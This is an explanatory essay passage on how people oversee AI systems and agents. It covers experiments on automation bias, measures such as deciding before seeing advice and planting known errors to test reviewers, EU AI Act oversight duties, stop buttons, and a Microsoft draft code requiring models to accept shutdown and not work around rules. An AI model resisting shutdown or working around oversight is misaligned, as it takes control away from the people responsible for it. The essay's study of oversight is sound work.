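People with the skill to judge a machine's advice may still approve it without using that skill. Designers can add small obstacles that make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such obstacles in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong. One design made them decide before they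 saw the advice and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait for the advice, and a third showed it only if they asked.

People who faced one of these obstacles followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice immediately, so they were more accurate on those questions. They still followed many of the AI's mistakes. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop people from following these mistakes. A company that chose a design by asking users which they liked would probably drop the most effective one.

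People who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how inclined someone is to make mental effort, benefited more from the obstacles. The people least inclined to question a machine may therefore get the least help.

Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is usually right, this could reduce overall accuracy.

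If the radiologist had to decide before seeing the CT tool's answer, she would have to read the whole scan alone, and the tool would save her no time. The hospital could instead ask her to do this for one scan in ten. It would then have a record of her independent conclusions, which it could use to compare her accuracy with the tool's and see whether either was getting worse. On the other nine scans, she could still copy the tool.

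### Remedies for people who supervise agents

Deciding first is one of about two dozen measures that Mitchell and colleagues list for people who supervise AI agents. They ran no experiment of their own, and much of the relevant evidence comes from systems simpler than AI agents.

| Proposal | What it involves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | People record their own decision before they see the agent's | Reduced reliance on wrong advice in 2021, but users disliked it |
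| Output on request | People choose whether and when to see the agent's output | Tested in the same 2021 experiment |
| Rotation | People alternate between work with and without AI | Manual work helped in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment but not significantly in Stader and colleagues' |
| Regular work without AI | People keep doing the underlying task themselves | No long-term measure of skill in any of the studies that Johnson pooled |
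| Watching for fewer questions | The employer checks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | New and untested |
| Watching the agent's style | The employer checks whether the agent's output becomes easier to skim as reviewers tire | New and untested |

Mitchell and colleagues point out that some measures keep working when a reviewer's judgement declines. A compulsory break helps reviewers who haven't noticed they are tired, but a prompt to consider what evidence would change their mind helps only if they think about it.

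An employer can also plant known mistakes in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly use X-ray machines that occasionally add the image of a weapon to a picture of a real bag.

Suppose an alert reviewer catches 90% of errors and a tired one catches 60%. The employer plants ten errors and orders a break if the reviewer misses three or more. This rule would send a tired reviewer on a break 83% of the time and an alert one 7% of the time. At 90 seconds per check, the ten errors would take 15 minutes, a quarter of the reviewer's time if they were all planted within an hour. Spreading them over a day would reveal the tiredness only after the reviewer had approved most of that day's requests.

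Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer can reduce this loss of trust by telling reviewers straight away which errors were planted. The employer must also make sure that a planted error does no harm if a reviewer approves it.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers may adapt to the measure too. If they know that the employer tracks review times, they can leave each request open for 90 seconds without reading it.

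A different approach is to ask reviewers for fewer decisions. The reviewer in the earlier example faces 120 requests an hour and can properly check 40. The employer could decide in advance that the agent may read files and run tests without approval. If those actions make up 80 of the requests, the reviewer can check all the others. Errors among the 80 would still get through unless automatic checks caught them, but the log would no longer record guesses as approvals.

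Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers who do not benefit from the output they approve. This is expensive with AI agents, because the person who approves an agent's actions is usually the one who wants the task finished. Separating the two roles means paying a second person, who needs time to understand the task.

### The power to stop and the power to steer

Even a skilled, alert reviewer can do little if the machine or the organisation ignores their decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

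- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two qualified people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

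Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 covers most of what an active participant needs, but people may still fail to oversee a system that allows them to. Knowing about automation bias, for example, did not help the students in Skitka's experiment notice unannounced events. Neither article explicitly requires people to practise working without the AI, although they may need that practice to know when to override it.

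A stop button is also useful only if the system shuts down when someone presses it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to tell how well models will follow it.

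Even a perfectly obedient model may leave a person unable to fix its mistakes. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database. After 4,000 records, an employee notices that it has been swapping the day and month in some dates of birth. She tells it to stop, and it does. The company now has 4,000 records in the new database, some of them wrong, and 6,000 in the old one. The wrong dates are hard to spot because they can look normal, as when a birthday on 5 March becomes 3 May.

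She needed to know very little to stop the agent. To correct the damage, she has to find out which dates it changed and whether colleagues have edited any of those records since. She must also be able to give the agent a better rule or finish the job herself. If she can do neither, she has to let the agent continue with the faulty rule or leave the job unfinished.

The company could have given her more control by making the agent work in batches of 100, keep the original records and wait for her to check each batch. She could then have corrected the rule after the first batch containing a wrong date, if she noticed the mistake. The work would have taken longer because the agent would have had to wait for her up to 100 times.

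### When there is no time for a person

Some tasks, such as high-frequency trading, leave no time for a person to check a batch or even press a button, so practice and authority are no use at the critical moment. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

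When a failure develops slightly more slowly, she thought people might "buy time" with responses practised until they need little thought. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and training that covers every category of failure. If the response takes more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should do some of them and a highly practised operator the rest. At Three Mile Island, the control rods dropped automatically within seconds, but the operators still had to manage the cooling.

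An automatic shutdown can be easier to test than a person or a complicated controller, because engineers can trigger it on purpose. If it works 3,000 times in a row under realistic conditions, and nobody changes it afterwards, that is good evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If a dangerous fault occurs every ten years on average, the shutdown would then fail to stop a fault less than once in 10,000 years.

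Bainbridge's rule does not specify who decides which costs are unacceptable. A company that profits from a process may accept a risk that its neighbours would not. It may also be tempted to hire a standby operator instead of paying for a reliable automatic response, even if no operator could react in time. In Tempe, Uber's software delayed braking for one second, relying partly on an operator it did not alert.
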